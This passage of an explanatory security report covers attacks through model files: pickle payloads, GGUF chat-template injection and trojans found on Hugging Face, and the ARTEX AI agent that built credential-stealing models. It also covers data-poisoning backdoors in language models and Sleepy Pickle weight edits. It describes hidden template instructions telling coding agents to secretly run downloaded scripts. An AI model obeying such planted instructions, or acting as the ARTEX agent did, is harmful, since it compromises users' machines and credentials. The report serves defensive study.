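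Pluto recommends treating model loading as code execution whatever the settings, and loading models in an isolated process that has no valuable credentials and cannot send data out. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, quotes similar advice from a security executive. These defences take more work than leaving a setting off, but they still help when the next flaw appears.

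### The agent that leaked its own keys

In November 2026 an attacker used repository code in the ordinary way, without exploiting any of these flaws. JFrog described the campaign on 24 November in a post, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup summarises. JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the malicious models. The agent was part of ARTEX, a system that uses language models to carry out cyberattacks, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

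Two weeks earlier, Ofonagoro (2026) had reported in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* that the security company Check Point had found criminals using ARTEX's agents for theft.

The attacker presented the first upload as an adapted version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model. Its `auto_map` entry pointed to the attacker's Python files, so if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the payload ran before the library read any weights. The repository also contained the same payload in two pickle files and an attack in its chat template. PyTorch's weights-only loader blocks the pickle files.

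The payload collected passwords and access keys from the computer's environment, along with details of its hardware and running programs. It then uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. Fourteen seconds after the agent published the model, the payload ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test. This exposed the agent's OpenAI key, its database password and its list of tasks. JFrog could see from the leak that the agent was also running a phishing server, which imitates a real website to trick people into giving up their passwords.

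The account published nine malformed repositories to test how a library loads another part of a language model. The agent had made an embarrassing mistake, but five hours after the first upload it returned under a new name with a supposed version of Mistral 7B, another well-known language model. This version avoided the hub's best-developed checks because it had no weights or pickle files for a scanner to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The payload now searched for folders and databases that seemed to belong to a particular system for running models.

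ThreatRoundup advises users to leave `trust_remote_code` off unless they have read the Python files, and to pin a revision when they turn it on. It also suggests letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. This would block the route this payload used to send out stolen credentials, though the payload would still run.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day: the two fake models, the nine tests and two repositories meant for stolen data. The last two were empty, and the only credentials known to have been stolen came from the agent's own machine. The payload could still have run elsewhere without leaving a trace in those repositories, for example on a server that blocked the upload.

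## Chat templates and hidden programs in GGUF files

A GGUF file holds a language model's settings and weights, without pickle instructions or Python files. An attacker can still use its chat template, the small script that formats each conversation before the model reads it. If the software that processes the template has a bug, the script may be able to run code on the host. Even without a bug, the template can make the model write a harmful command, which does nothing until a person or another program runs it.

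### Why people use GGUF

Suppose the road-sign engineer also wants a chatbot to help with programming, but the company does not allow its code to leave the building. The engineer can download a language model and run it on a laptop if it fits in the laptop's memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Storing the weights less precisely, which developers call quantisation, usually makes the answers a little worse. GGUF supports several levels of precision, and popular programs such as Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp can open the files, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次*, 2026).

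The format's designers wanted a single file to hold everything a program needs to load the model, according to Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the official specification. The documentation for ggml, the software library behind GGUF, gives the order of the contents:

1. A short header identifies the format and gives the number of tensors and settings.
2. The metadata holds the settings, each with a name and a value. The chat template is one of them.
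3. A table gives each tensor's name, shape, number type and location.
4. The weights fill the rest of the file.

The loading program reads the data at the locations listed in the table and rebuilds the tensors with its own code, much as a safetensors loader does. Zhao and colleagues knew of no way to inject code into GGUF when they rated it in 2024. That assessment is fair for the weights but fits the metadata less well, because one of the metadata settings is a script.

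In January 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 180,000 quantised models, about 88% of them in GGUF, according to the security company Pillar Security. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a study of GGUF templates, counted 156,838 GGUF models in the same month from a little over 2,500 accounts, or about 60 models per account. Many of these accounts republish models that others trained, so an engineer who wants a well-known company's model may download a stranger's copy.

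### What the template does to a conversation

A language model continues a piece of text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it on conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. Each family of models has its own markers, and the answers get worse if the software running the model uses the wrong ones. The chat template is a short program that adds the right markers. It is written in Jinja2, a language that web developers also use to fill in pages.

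Suppose the engineer asks the chatbot how to sort a list, gets an answer, and then asks for a faster way. The software now has three messages. The template goes through them in order and, for each one, writes a marker for the speaker, the message, and an end marker. It then writes the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continues from there. The software repeats this process before every reply.

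A template can also contain conditions. It might describe the available tools only when there are some, or insert a default system message if the developer has not written one. A system message contains general instructions, such as "answer briefly", and models learn to give it a lot of weight. The chat window normally doesn't show this added text, so an attacker who edits the template can give the model instructions in every conversation without the user seeing them.

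### When the software lets a template run code

Jinja2 is written in Python, and its templates work with Python objects, such as the list of messages. In Jinja2's ordinary mode, a template can follow the attributes of a harmless object to Python's built-in functions, and from there to a function that starts other programs. This causes no trouble when a website's owner wrote the templates, but it is dangerous when the template comes from a stranger's model file.

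In May 2024 a researcher known as retr0reg showed that llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, ran models' templates in the ordinary mode. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) describes the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, and rates its severity at 9.6 out of 10. When a user opened a GGUF file without choosing a chat format, the package checked the template in the file's metadata. If it recognised a standard template, it used its own version. Otherwise, when the user sent a message, it ran the file's template, including any code an attacker had put in it.

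JFrog's *GGUF-SSTI* describes the code as running when the model loads, but the package only prepared the template at that point. An engineer who opened the file and closed it without chatting would not have triggered the code.

The changelog for llama-cpp-python shows that the developers added Jinja2 templates in version 0.2.30, the first affected version, and began setting the chat format automatically from GGUF files in version 0.2.37. They fixed the flaw in version 0.2.72 by switching to Jinja2's immutable sandbox, which prevents templates from accessing Python's internals or changing the objects they receive. Ordinary chat templates still work because they only need to loop through messages, check conditions and join text.

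Hugging Face then checked more than 116,000 GGUF models for malicious templates. Its script, described in *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024), downloaded only the start of each file, ran the template in a sandbox, and searched it for suspicious text. About 46,000 models had a template. The text search flagged roughly 70, but the only dangerous one was retr0reg's demonstration. This suggests that few attackers, if any, had used the flaw on Hugging Face, although the check would have missed any models already deleted.

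Other developers made the same mistake later. On 20 April 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that a malicious model could run code on servers using SGLang, a program that serves a model to many users at once. The flaw, CVE-2026-5760, was in the part of SGLang that ranks documents by relevance, where an ordinary ranking request could run the malicious template. CERT/CC recommended the same sandbox that llama-cpp-python had adopted two years earlier, but got no response from SGLang's maintainers before it published the warning. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists all versions before 0.5.11 as affected. According to The Hacker News (2026), in late 2025 the developers of vLLM, a similar program, had dealt with a less severe flaw in how it handled templates.

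These are faults in particular programs, and installing a fixed version removes them. Llama.cpp itself is written in C++, and Düzgün explains that such programs run templates in a restricted engine without Python. The code in retr0reg's demonstration has nothing to call in such an engine.

### When the template works as intended

An attacker who uses the template only to add text needs no such flaw. Pillar Security described this method in July 2025 under the name "Poisoned GGUF Templates". It also warned that a repository's web page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one, so users have to check the file itself. Fogel and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 18 models and four programs for running them. Their tests included templates that stay inactive until the user types a certain phrase.

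Text in a template can also improve a model's behaviour. In one of Pillar's tests, a protective template combined with a safety-focused system message raised the rate at which seven models refused jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions) by an average of 12.5%.

Anyone who opens a template can read the added instructions, so detection is easy in principle. Pillar thinks the problem is that people don't treat templates as code that needs checking.

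### Malspark's scan

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for a security project called Malspark. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these repositories contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them. Some of the templates came from safetensors and PyTorch models, which keep the template in a separate file.

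Düzgün found five malicious models, or about one in every 45,000 GGUF repositories. They came from two accounts, and all five were labelled "uncensored" or something similar, meaning that somebody had altered the model to refuse fewer requests. Such models rarely come from the original developer, so users have to trust whoever made the changes. These users may also be less surprised by odd behaviour.

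The account "Mir2k" uploaded two models, on 22 and 24 November, each with a Windows program hidden inside its file. The program sat outside the areas that the file's table points to. Software such as llama.cpp never reads that part, so the models loaded and answered normally. Their templates were harmless until 26 November, when the account replaced them with versions that instructed the model to begin every reply with a particular command. The command would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it if the user copied it into PowerShell, the Windows tool for typing commands.

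That program, which Düzgün calls "ollie", is a remote access trojan. It can record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam, steal passwords saved in browsers, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer is idle. It also targets cryptocurrency wallets. It cannot read passwords protected by Chrome's newer encryption, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German news report by KIberblick. Antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag the model files when Düzgün tested them.

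The second account, "timdedid", published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, aimed at people interested in computer security. These files contained no hidden program, but their template added a fake system instruction when the user's message included a certain common phrase. The instruction was for coding agents (programs that let a language model run commands on a computer) to download a script from a website and run it out of sight. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody outside the attack knows what it would have done.

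Both parts of the Mir2k method were already known. EvilModel hid malware inside a model's weights in 2021, and Pillar described harmful templates in 2025. But Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker combining a program stored in a model file with a template changed days later.

### Why 2,428 downloads are not 2,428 infections

By 27 November Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of the five models. Düzgün's headline describes these as "2400+ Victims", although Düzgün notes in the report that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

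Downloading a model was not enough to cause harm. The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the downloads. Anyone who downloaded them before 26 November got the trojan but not the altered template that prompts its use. The published figures do not separate earlier downloads from later ones, but the altered templates had been online for only about a day when Düzgün counted. Anyone who got an altered template also had to be using Windows and run a command that appeared for no apparent reason at the top of every answer. Some would have run it, since people commonly copy commands from chatbots.

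The other 482 downloads were of the timdedid models. For this attack to work, the user had to have an agent with permission to run PowerShell commands, and the model had to follow the fake instruction. The copied model has only 1.7 billion weights, and people probably seldom choose one that small to control an agent.

Düzgün treats the download count as the maximum number of people who could have been affected, but the true maximum could be higher. Faisal reports that the count had reached 2,807 by 28 November, and it never included copies hosted elsewhere, such as the copy of the timdedid model in Ollama's public library, which had 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed that the two files were identical without downloading the model, by comparing their hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. The number of infections could be zero or several hundred, and no source provides evidence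 to narrow it down.

### What the hubs did

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November for breaking its content policy. The Ollama copy was still available a day later. Disabling a repository also doesn't affect files people have already downloaded.

Hugging Face had not caught the files on its own. Its *Malware Scanning* describes a virus scan of every file, but KIberblick reports that, according to the documentation in late November, the scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. Most language models are bigger than that. A virus scanner would also have found no program in the timdedid files, only a few lines of text addressed to an agent.

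Düzgün released a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks a file's template, looks for data outside the model, and can rebuild a clean copy with the same weights. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which was two days old, and sensibly advises users to read its code first. Converting a model to safetensors would remove a program stored in this way, because the safetensors loader rejects files with space that no tensor uses, but it would not remove a harmful template. ThreatRoundup suggests loading the model with a reviewed template instead of the one in the file. An engineer could take that template from the original developer's repository.

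### Storing a program, running it and getting someone to run it

| Case | Where the attacker's program was | What would start it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration for llama-cpp-python | In the chat template | The software, when the user sent a message |
| Mir2k, before 26 November | In the model file | Nothing |
| Mir2k, from 26 November | In the model file | The user, by running a command the model wrote |
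| timdedid | On a website | A coding agent, by running a command the model wrote |

Before 26 November, the Mir2k files contained a program but could not run it. Separate software was also needed to extract the malware from EvilModel's weights. Neither case counts as remote code execution, because a stored program does nothing until something starts it. A company would still want to know that it had such a file on its servers.

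The llama-cpp-python case clearly counts as remote code execution through a model file, but only loosely as execution "through a model". The victim only had to chat with the model for a fault in the software to run the attacker's code. The template runs before the model reads anything, so the model's answers played no part, and the attack would have worked just as well with random weights.

The attack in the later Mir2k files works only if the user acts on the model's output. If someone ran the command, the result would still meet the usual definition of remote code execution, which includes attacks that need the victim's help. But no software malfunctioned, so llama.cpp's developers have no bug to fix. Defenders would find it more useful to treat Mir2k as a trick played on the user that leads to remote code execution if it works.

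When the agent is allowed to run commands without asking, the timdedid attack is closer to the llama-cpp-python flaw than to Mir2k. The user types an ordinary question, and a stranger's script runs before anyone has seen the command. The weak point is then the agent's permissions. If the engineer has to approve each command, the attack again depends on a person making a mistake. In both cases, running the agent on a separate machine with no valuable data would limit the damage.

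None of these attacks involved training the model or required changes to its training data, and gguf-radar can remove both the hidden program and the harmful template without changing any weights. Speakers at a November talk hosted by OWASP (2026), a non-profit that promotes software security, call a template with a trigger phrase a "conditional backdoor" and note that one this persistent would normally require poisoned data or edited weights. To the user, it closely resembles a backdoor in the weights, because the model behaves well until the phrase appears. But the model has not learned the behaviour. The behaviour disappears if the engineer loads the same weights with the original developer's template, whereas a backdoor in the weights would remain.

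## Why poisoning research leaves code execution out

Data poisoning researchers would leave out nearly every attack described so far, from malicious pickles to harmful chat templates, because the attackers changed nothing that a model had learned. Some researchers exclude code execution explicitly, while others define poisoning in a way that rules it out without mentioning it. Separating the two kinds of attack makes sense in experiments, since they need different measurements, but less sense in advice for people who download models, because those people face both.

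### Where different authors draw the line

For their review of poisoning research, Fendley and colleagues gathered papers whose abstract or introduction contained certain keywords, then chose by hand the 65 that met their criteria. The main criterion was that an attacker must modify a model's data or training, rather than attack a model that is already trained. This excludes a malicious pickle, though the criterion doesn't mention it, because the pickle's payload runs after training has ended.

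The software security non-profit OWASP includes data and model poisoning in its list of ten main risks to applications built on language models. The entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, warns about malicious pickling but describes it as a risk "beyond data poisoning". It then lists ten defences, such as recording where training data came from, vetting data suppliers and watching the training loss for odd patterns. None of them is a restricted loader or a safer file format, so readers don't learn how to defend against malicious pickles.

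NIST, the US standards institute, has changed how it separates code execution from poisoning. The 2023 edition of its taxonomy (NIST, 2024) gave deserialisation its own subsection under supply-chain attacks, just before the one on poisoning. The deserialisation subsection listed pickle, PyTorch, joblib, NumPy and TensorFlow files as ones that can run arbitrary code when loaded, and the advice that followed included adopting safetensors.

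Vassilev and colleagues wrote the 2025 edition, which NIST released on 24 March that year. The part on supply-chain attacks now covers data poisoning, model poisoning and defences. It no longer has a subsection on deserialisation, which had included advice about safetensors, and the contents, attack index and glossary have no entry for deserialisation. The edition also drops source code from its list of things that an attacker of generative AI might control. That item had included malicious code wrapped around a harmless model. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the field they cover consists of attacks on the "statistical and data-based properties" of machine learning.

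The introduction to the earlier edition had already left it to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies to cover attacks on the platforms that run models, so the subsection on deserialisation did not fit the stated scope well. The 2025 edition is more consistent, though a passage on model poisoning still refers to models "poisoned with malicious code".

The first author continued to warn about pickle files. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides introducing the new edition, lists the same file formats as the deleted subsection, in almost the same words. The slides list them under "model delivery attacks", separate from data and model poisoning.

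Conversely, researchers who defend against malicious files leave out altered weights. Kellas and colleagues, who built PickleBall, explicitly exclude them, along with data-processing programs and tampering with the library that loads the model. They also exclude pickles that only make a program crash or stall, reasoning that these give an attacker less power. Qin and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to run code while a model loads, so their study doesn't cover altered weights.

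| Source | What it covers | What it leaves out | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fendley and colleagues | Attacks on training data or the training procedure | Code that runs on loading | By definition |
| OWASP, poisoning entry | Data and model poisoning | Malicious pickling | Expressly, but with a warning |
| NIST, 2024 | Poisoning and deserialisation | Attacks on the platform | Expressly |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | Attacks on the statistical properties of machine learning | Attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks | Expressly, but without listing deserialisation |
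| Kellas and colleagues | Pickle instructions that run code | Altered weights | Expressly |
| Qin and colleagues | Code that runs on loading | Altered weights | By definition |

### The host or the learned behaviour

A malicious file harms the computer that loads it, whereas a poisoned model gives answers the attacker chose, so the two attacks need different repairs. If a payload ran on the road-sign engineer's laptop and stole passwords, deleting the model would not make them safe again. The engineer would have to replace every credential the payload could reach and probably reinstall the system. If the model had instead learned to misread stop signs with a yellow sticker, the engineer would have to replace or retrain it, because it would make the same mistake on a new laptop.

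The distinction is less clear when a model can take actions. In an OWASP example, a backdoor trigger could lead to "data exfiltration or hidden command execution". If a coding agent's model has learned to issue a harmful command whenever it reads a certain phrase, an attacker who poisoned the model can compromise the host. Poisoning research can explain how the model learned to write the command. Whether the command runs depends on the agent's permissions, which a researcher who examines only the model's text would not test. Sleepy Pickle works in the opposite direction, using code execution from a pickle file to alter the model as it loads.

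This is a good reason to separate the two in most cases, but it depends on the model only producing answers, as the road-sign model does. It doesn't apply to an agent with access to a company's servers.

### A loader or a training run

A loader carries out the instructions in a pickle file one by one, regardless of what the model has learned. Poisoning is much less certain for an attacker, who supplies training examples from which the model may not learn the intended behaviour. A researcher can often tell whether a pickle is malicious by running it once on an isolated computer, but has to train several models to find out how reliably a poisoning attack works.

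This difference matters most to Vassilev and colleagues, and it explains their focus on statistical properties. However, some attacks they include also depend on control of software. In the attack on dropout, the attacker manipulates the randomness in the training program. In an architectural backdoor, the attacker changes the structure of the model during training so that a trigger controls its behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues class both as poisoning because the harm appears in the model's predictions. Whether an attack that uses code counts as poisoning therefore depends partly on whether the code changes the model or attacks the computer.

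Fendley and colleagues' distinction between training and a finished model has a different problem. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers directly edited the weights of a finished language model to make it spread false information, then published it on Hugging Face. Vassilev and colleagues would call this model poisoning, since their definition includes direct changes to a trained model. On a strict reading, Fendley and colleagues would exclude it, because nobody modified the data or the training. Yet the harm is entirely in the model's answers, and a restricted loader would not prevent it. Separating attacks by whether they affect the host or the model's behaviour works better here than separating them by whether they happen before or after training.

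### What poisoning researchers measure

Poisoning researchers mainly report the poison rate (poisoned examples as a share of the training data), the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger, and clean performance on inputs without it. Fendley and colleagues' formula for attack success also allows partial success, for example when the attacker wants insulting text and some outputs are more insulting than others.

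Suppose a lab trains a language model on 100,000 documents, and an attacker has poisoned 250 of them. The poison rate is 0.25%. The lab then tries 1,000 prompts with the trigger, and 900 produce the attacker's result, so the attack success rate is 90%. On 1,000 ordinary prompts, the model gives 950 good answers, the same number as a model trained on clean data, so clean performance is unchanged at 95%.

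A second attacker takes the model trained on clean data, adds a payload to its pickle file and publishes it, without changing any of the 100,000 documents.

| Model | Poison rate | Attack success rate | Clean performance | Host after loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0% | 95% | Safe |
| Poisoned | 0.25% | 90% | 95% | Safe |
| Clean weights in a malicious pickle | 0% | 0% | 95% | Compromised |

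The first and last rows differ only in the final column, which poisoning studies do not normally include. A researcher could redefine attack success rate as the share of loads on which the payload ran, and for many pickle attacks it would be close to 100%. But that rate would not be comparable to the 90%, which is a share of prompts.

Tests of loaders, in turn, can miss poisoning. In the PickleBall test, a harmless model only had to load and give its usual answers. The poisoned model in the table, saved with ordinary pickle instructions, could do the same, though its usual answers would include the ones the attacker chose.

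The poison rate also depends on whether the researcher counts documents or tokens. If the 250 poisoned documents are twice as long as the others, they make up 0.25% of the documents but about 0.5% of the tokens. Language model researchers often count tokens, so two studies can report different rates for similar attacks.

### The 2025 poisoning experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments up to that time on poisoning during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the training data or only a fixed number of documents.

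Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must poison a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This assumption makes large models look hard to poison, because developers train them on more text. The biggest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens, so an attacker would have to poison 260 million tokens to reach 0.1%.

The planted behaviour was simply to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

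The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents did not reliably produce a backdoor.

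The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model, when trained on its usual amount of text, and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. A poison rate of 0.1% would have meant about 600 times as much poisoned text for the largest model as the attacker needed. The poison rate alone is therefore a poor guide to danger, even for the attacks it was designed to describe.

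In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in an existing model with 6.9 billion weights. They resumed its training from the halfway point and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Besides attack success and clean accuracy, they measured near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when a prompt contains something similar to the trigger. This shows whether the model has learned the exact trigger or a broader pattern.

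They also tested fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model. Here the backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The model still behaved normally without the trigger, and it scored about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

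These results are strong evidence about how models learn simple backdoors, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training that developers give a chatbot before release. In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that varied in ways they could not explain. Models may also need more poisoned examples to learn more complicated behaviour, such as taking a harmful action as an agent.

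All these measurements concern the text a model produces. The team had no reason to record whether a loader started another program or contacted a server, because the attacker they studied could change only training examples. If somebody had put a payload in the file of one of the 72 models, that model's perplexity scores would have been the same.

### Which defences work

| Defence | Effect on code in a model file | Effect on a learned backdoor |
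|---|---|---|
| Restricted loader | Refuses callables that are not on its list | None |
| Safetensors | Leaves no instructions to run | None |
| Filtering training data | None | Removes poisoned examples that the filter recognises |
| Reconstructing the trigger | None | Can work if the trigger always looks the same |
| Further training on clean data | None | May weaken or remove the backdoor |
| File hashes and signatures | Reveal changes made after the publisher signed the file | The same |
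| Isolated computer | Limits what a payload can reach | Does not change the model's answers |

Most of these defences work against only one of the attacks, which is perhaps the best practical reason to study the attacks separately. Vassilev's slides describe raw weights as "meaningless to scan" because the numbers alone do not show how a model behaves. The slides also recommend scanning downloaded models before use, which is consistent if the scan is for code. "Meaningless" is a little strong, though, because researchers have built programs that try to recognise backdoored models. One such method required training thousands of other models first, far more work than a pickle scan, which takes a fraction of a second.

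The defences also differ in how much they can guarantee. A restricted loader that works correctly blocks every unapproved callable, including those used in new attacks. Guarantees against backdoors are more limited. Vassilev and colleagues list several certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against some poisoning attacks, but say that applying such techniques to very large models is a challenge. They also cite research showing that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data without making some assumption about the attack. A single "detection rate" for both malicious pickles and backdoors would hide this difference.

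Hashes and signatures are the main exception in the table, because they protect the file against any tampering on its way to the user. The engineer can compare hashes to check that the downloaded copy is the one the lab published. But this does not help if the lab is the attacker, or if it unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data and then signed the result.

### Who has to act

When a loader has a flaw, its developers can release a fixed version and the flaw gets an entry in a public catalogue, so users know what to install. Poisoned models have no equivalent process, and updating PyTorch does not remove the poisoned behaviour. The lab has to notice the behaviour, trace it to the bad training examples, and repair or retrain the model.

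The division of responsibility is less clear in practice. Pickle runs code by design, so its developers have no flaw to fix. Siddiq and colleagues describe three parties who rely on one another: users trust a hub's default settings and reputation, its operators trust contributors to publish safely, and contributors depend on the hub to isolate and check code. If an attacker steals a lab's login, each of the three might have prevented the harm, whether the attacker uploads malicious code or backdoored weights. Responsibility is therefore the weakest reason for treating the attacks separately.

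Separation also creates a risk that nobody will study malicious model files. NIST observed in the 2024 edition that open-source models and data "have typically been out of scope for traditional cybersecurity", and poisoning researchers may leave the files to that field. Security researchers have studied the problem, though, by searching hubs for malicious files, building loaders and measuring how common repository code is. The gap is now more noticeable in general guidance than in research.

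### Shared hubs and misplaced trust

One objection to the separation is that both attacks reach people in the same way. For example, an attacker who steals a trusted account's login can upload either a payload or a backdoor. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* makes this point about trust and notes its overlap with the entry on poisoning. In one of its scenarios, an attacker exploits the removal of WizardLM, a popular language model, by publishing a fake version under the same name that contains both malware and backdoors.

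This is a good argument for studying the whole route. A researcher who wants to know why people trust a download count, or whether signatures would stop impostors, has no reason to consider only one kind of harm. It is a weaker argument for combining the experiments, because once the fake model is on the engineer's computer, researchers need one test for what the file does when it loads and another for what the model has learned.

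### Two meanings of "poisoning"

In machine learning, "poisoning" usually refers to changing what a model learns. Security researchers often use the word for malicious code too, so a reader might expect poisoning research to include it. For example, Siddiq and colleagues describe a hijacked account distributing "poisoned models", meaning models with harmful Python files. They also describe poisoning a cache, which means replacing the stored copy of a file with a malicious one. In both cases, poisoning means contaminating something before somebody else uses it.

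Fendley and colleagues call the term "poisoning" "underspecified" even within machine learning, because some authors limit it to training data and others include changes to the training procedure. "Malicious code" is ambiguous too. In their review it can mean code that a poisoned model writes for a user, such as an insecure suggestion from a programming assistant, rather than code that runs when the model loads.

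OWASP mixes the meanings in one example, in which a compromised model "introduces malicious code, causing biased outputs in certain contexts". Code can change a model's outputs, but weights can also produce biased outputs without any malicious code. A company that read this example and scanned its files for code might wrongly conclude that it had checked for bias.

These subjects share vocabulary, so more precise terms than "poisoning" help keep them separate. A reader who sees "data poisoning", "altered weights" or "code that runs on loading" knows what to look for.

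### When "out of scope" sounds like "unimportant"

A more serious worry is that readers will take an exclusion to mean the risk is small. Most researchers try to prevent this. Vassilev and colleagues call the supply-chain risks they leave out critical, and Kellas and colleagues recommend other layers of defence against altered weights. But many people who use a taxonomy will look up an entry without reading the introduction.

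The 2025 NIST edition makes that easy. Its new index gives each attack an identification number, and Vassilev hopes that companies will use the index to build products for checking compliance. Under supply-chain attacks, it lists only model poisoning. If a company used the index as a checklist, its staff could test a downloaded model for backdoors, tick the only supply-chain item, and still expose the host by loading the model from a pickle file with no restrictions.

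NIST could fairly reply that a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning should not have to repeat the whole of computer security, and that its guidance on secure software development covers the rest. But it could easily add an index entry for deserialisation that sends readers to that guidance without bringing the attack into the taxonomy. Researchers could also name the attack they exclude, as Kellas and colleagues do. An exclusion by definition is harder to notice, because only readers who already know about malicious pickles can see that they are missing.

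## Sleepy Pickle and other attacks that combine the two

Running code on a computer and changing a model's behaviour are separate harms, but an attacker can use either one to cause the other. Code that runs while a model loads can alter the model, and a poisoned model can write a harmful command that a person or an agent then runs. An attacker can also put a malicious loader and a backdoor in the same download, and each works without the other.

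### Code that changes a model as it loads

In June 2024, Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* introduced Sleepy Pickle, in which the payload attacks the model instead of the computer. Someone who publishes a malicious pickle doesn't know what kind of machine will load it, and an isolated machine may have nothing to steal and no way to send data out. The payload can still attack the model there, because the same program is loading it. The harm then falls on whoever relies on the model's answers.

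A Sleepy Pickle payload can alter a model's weights or replace one of the functions attached to it, such as the one that takes an input and returns an answer.

Trail of Bits altered the weights of GPT-2-XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers used a modified version of Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published technique for rewriting a single fact in a language model. They computed a weight change that would make the model treat drinking bleach as a cure for flu and leave its other knowledge intact. They then added a payload containing this change to a pickle file of the original weights. When someone loads the file, the pickle machine rebuilds the harmless model, and the payload alters it in memory.

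The addition can make up less than 0.1% of the file. GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion weights, which take up roughly 6 gigabytes at 32 bits each, so 0.1% is about 6 megabytes. The change is small because of its form. In its published version, ROME edits one grid of weights using two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*:

new weight in row *i*, column *j* = old weight + *u*ᵢ × *v*ⱼ.

The grid that ROME edits in GPT-2-XL has 10.24 million weights (6,400 × 1,600), but the two lists together contain only 8,000 numbers.

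Trail of Bits showed that the method works by having the altered model give the bad advice, but published no attack success rate or measure of clean performance to show how reliable it is.

Two other demonstrations replaced the model's functions. In one, the altered model recorded the private text that users submitted and returned all of it to anyone whose document contained a secret word. A firewall would not stop this theft, because the model sends out the stolen text as an ordinary answer. In the other, a model that summarises web pages added malicious links to its summaries.

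### Why the stored weights look clean

Suppose one weight in the lab's road-sign model is 0.42, and a Sleepy Pickle payload changes it to 0.57 during loading. An analyst who extracts the weights from the suspicious file and compares them with the lab's will find 0.42 in both, because the altered number exists only in the memory of the computer that loaded the model. The analyst would have to compare the weights after loading to find it, and even that would miss a payload that replaced a function instead of a weight.

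The attack leaves its payload on the disk but not the altered model, so Trail of Bits' claim that it leaves "no trace" there is only partly true. The extra instructions remain in the pickle file, where a scanner may find them, and they change the file's hash. Testing the loaded model is less dependable. The GPT-2-XL payload checked a setting on the computer before acting, so on some machines the model would have passed every test.

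Saving the model again can make the change permanent, because the new file includes any weights the payload has altered. It would not include the payload itself, so Trail of Bits expected that a user who adapted the model and saved a new file would probably disable the attack. The second part of Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes a variant, Sticky Pickle, that also copies the payload into each new pickle file.

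A common piece of advice is to convert a pickled model to safetensors inside an isolated environment, as David Brauchler of the security company NCC Group suggests in Dark Reading's *'Sleepy Pickle' Exploit Subtly Poisons ML Models*. This protects the engineer's computer and removes the payload. However, if the conversion program loads the pickle without restrictions, Sleepy Pickle runs and alters the weights, which the program then saves as a safetensors file with no code in it. The program therefore needs a restricted loader as well as isolation.

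### Which loading defences stop it

PyTorch's weights-only loader and PickleBall should both stop Sleepy Pickle, because the payload has to call a function that neither allows. Kellas and colleagues explicitly considered attackers who overwrite one of the model's functions with a payload that runs later. PickleBall's inert placeholders also block this attack if the payload needs a forbidden callable.

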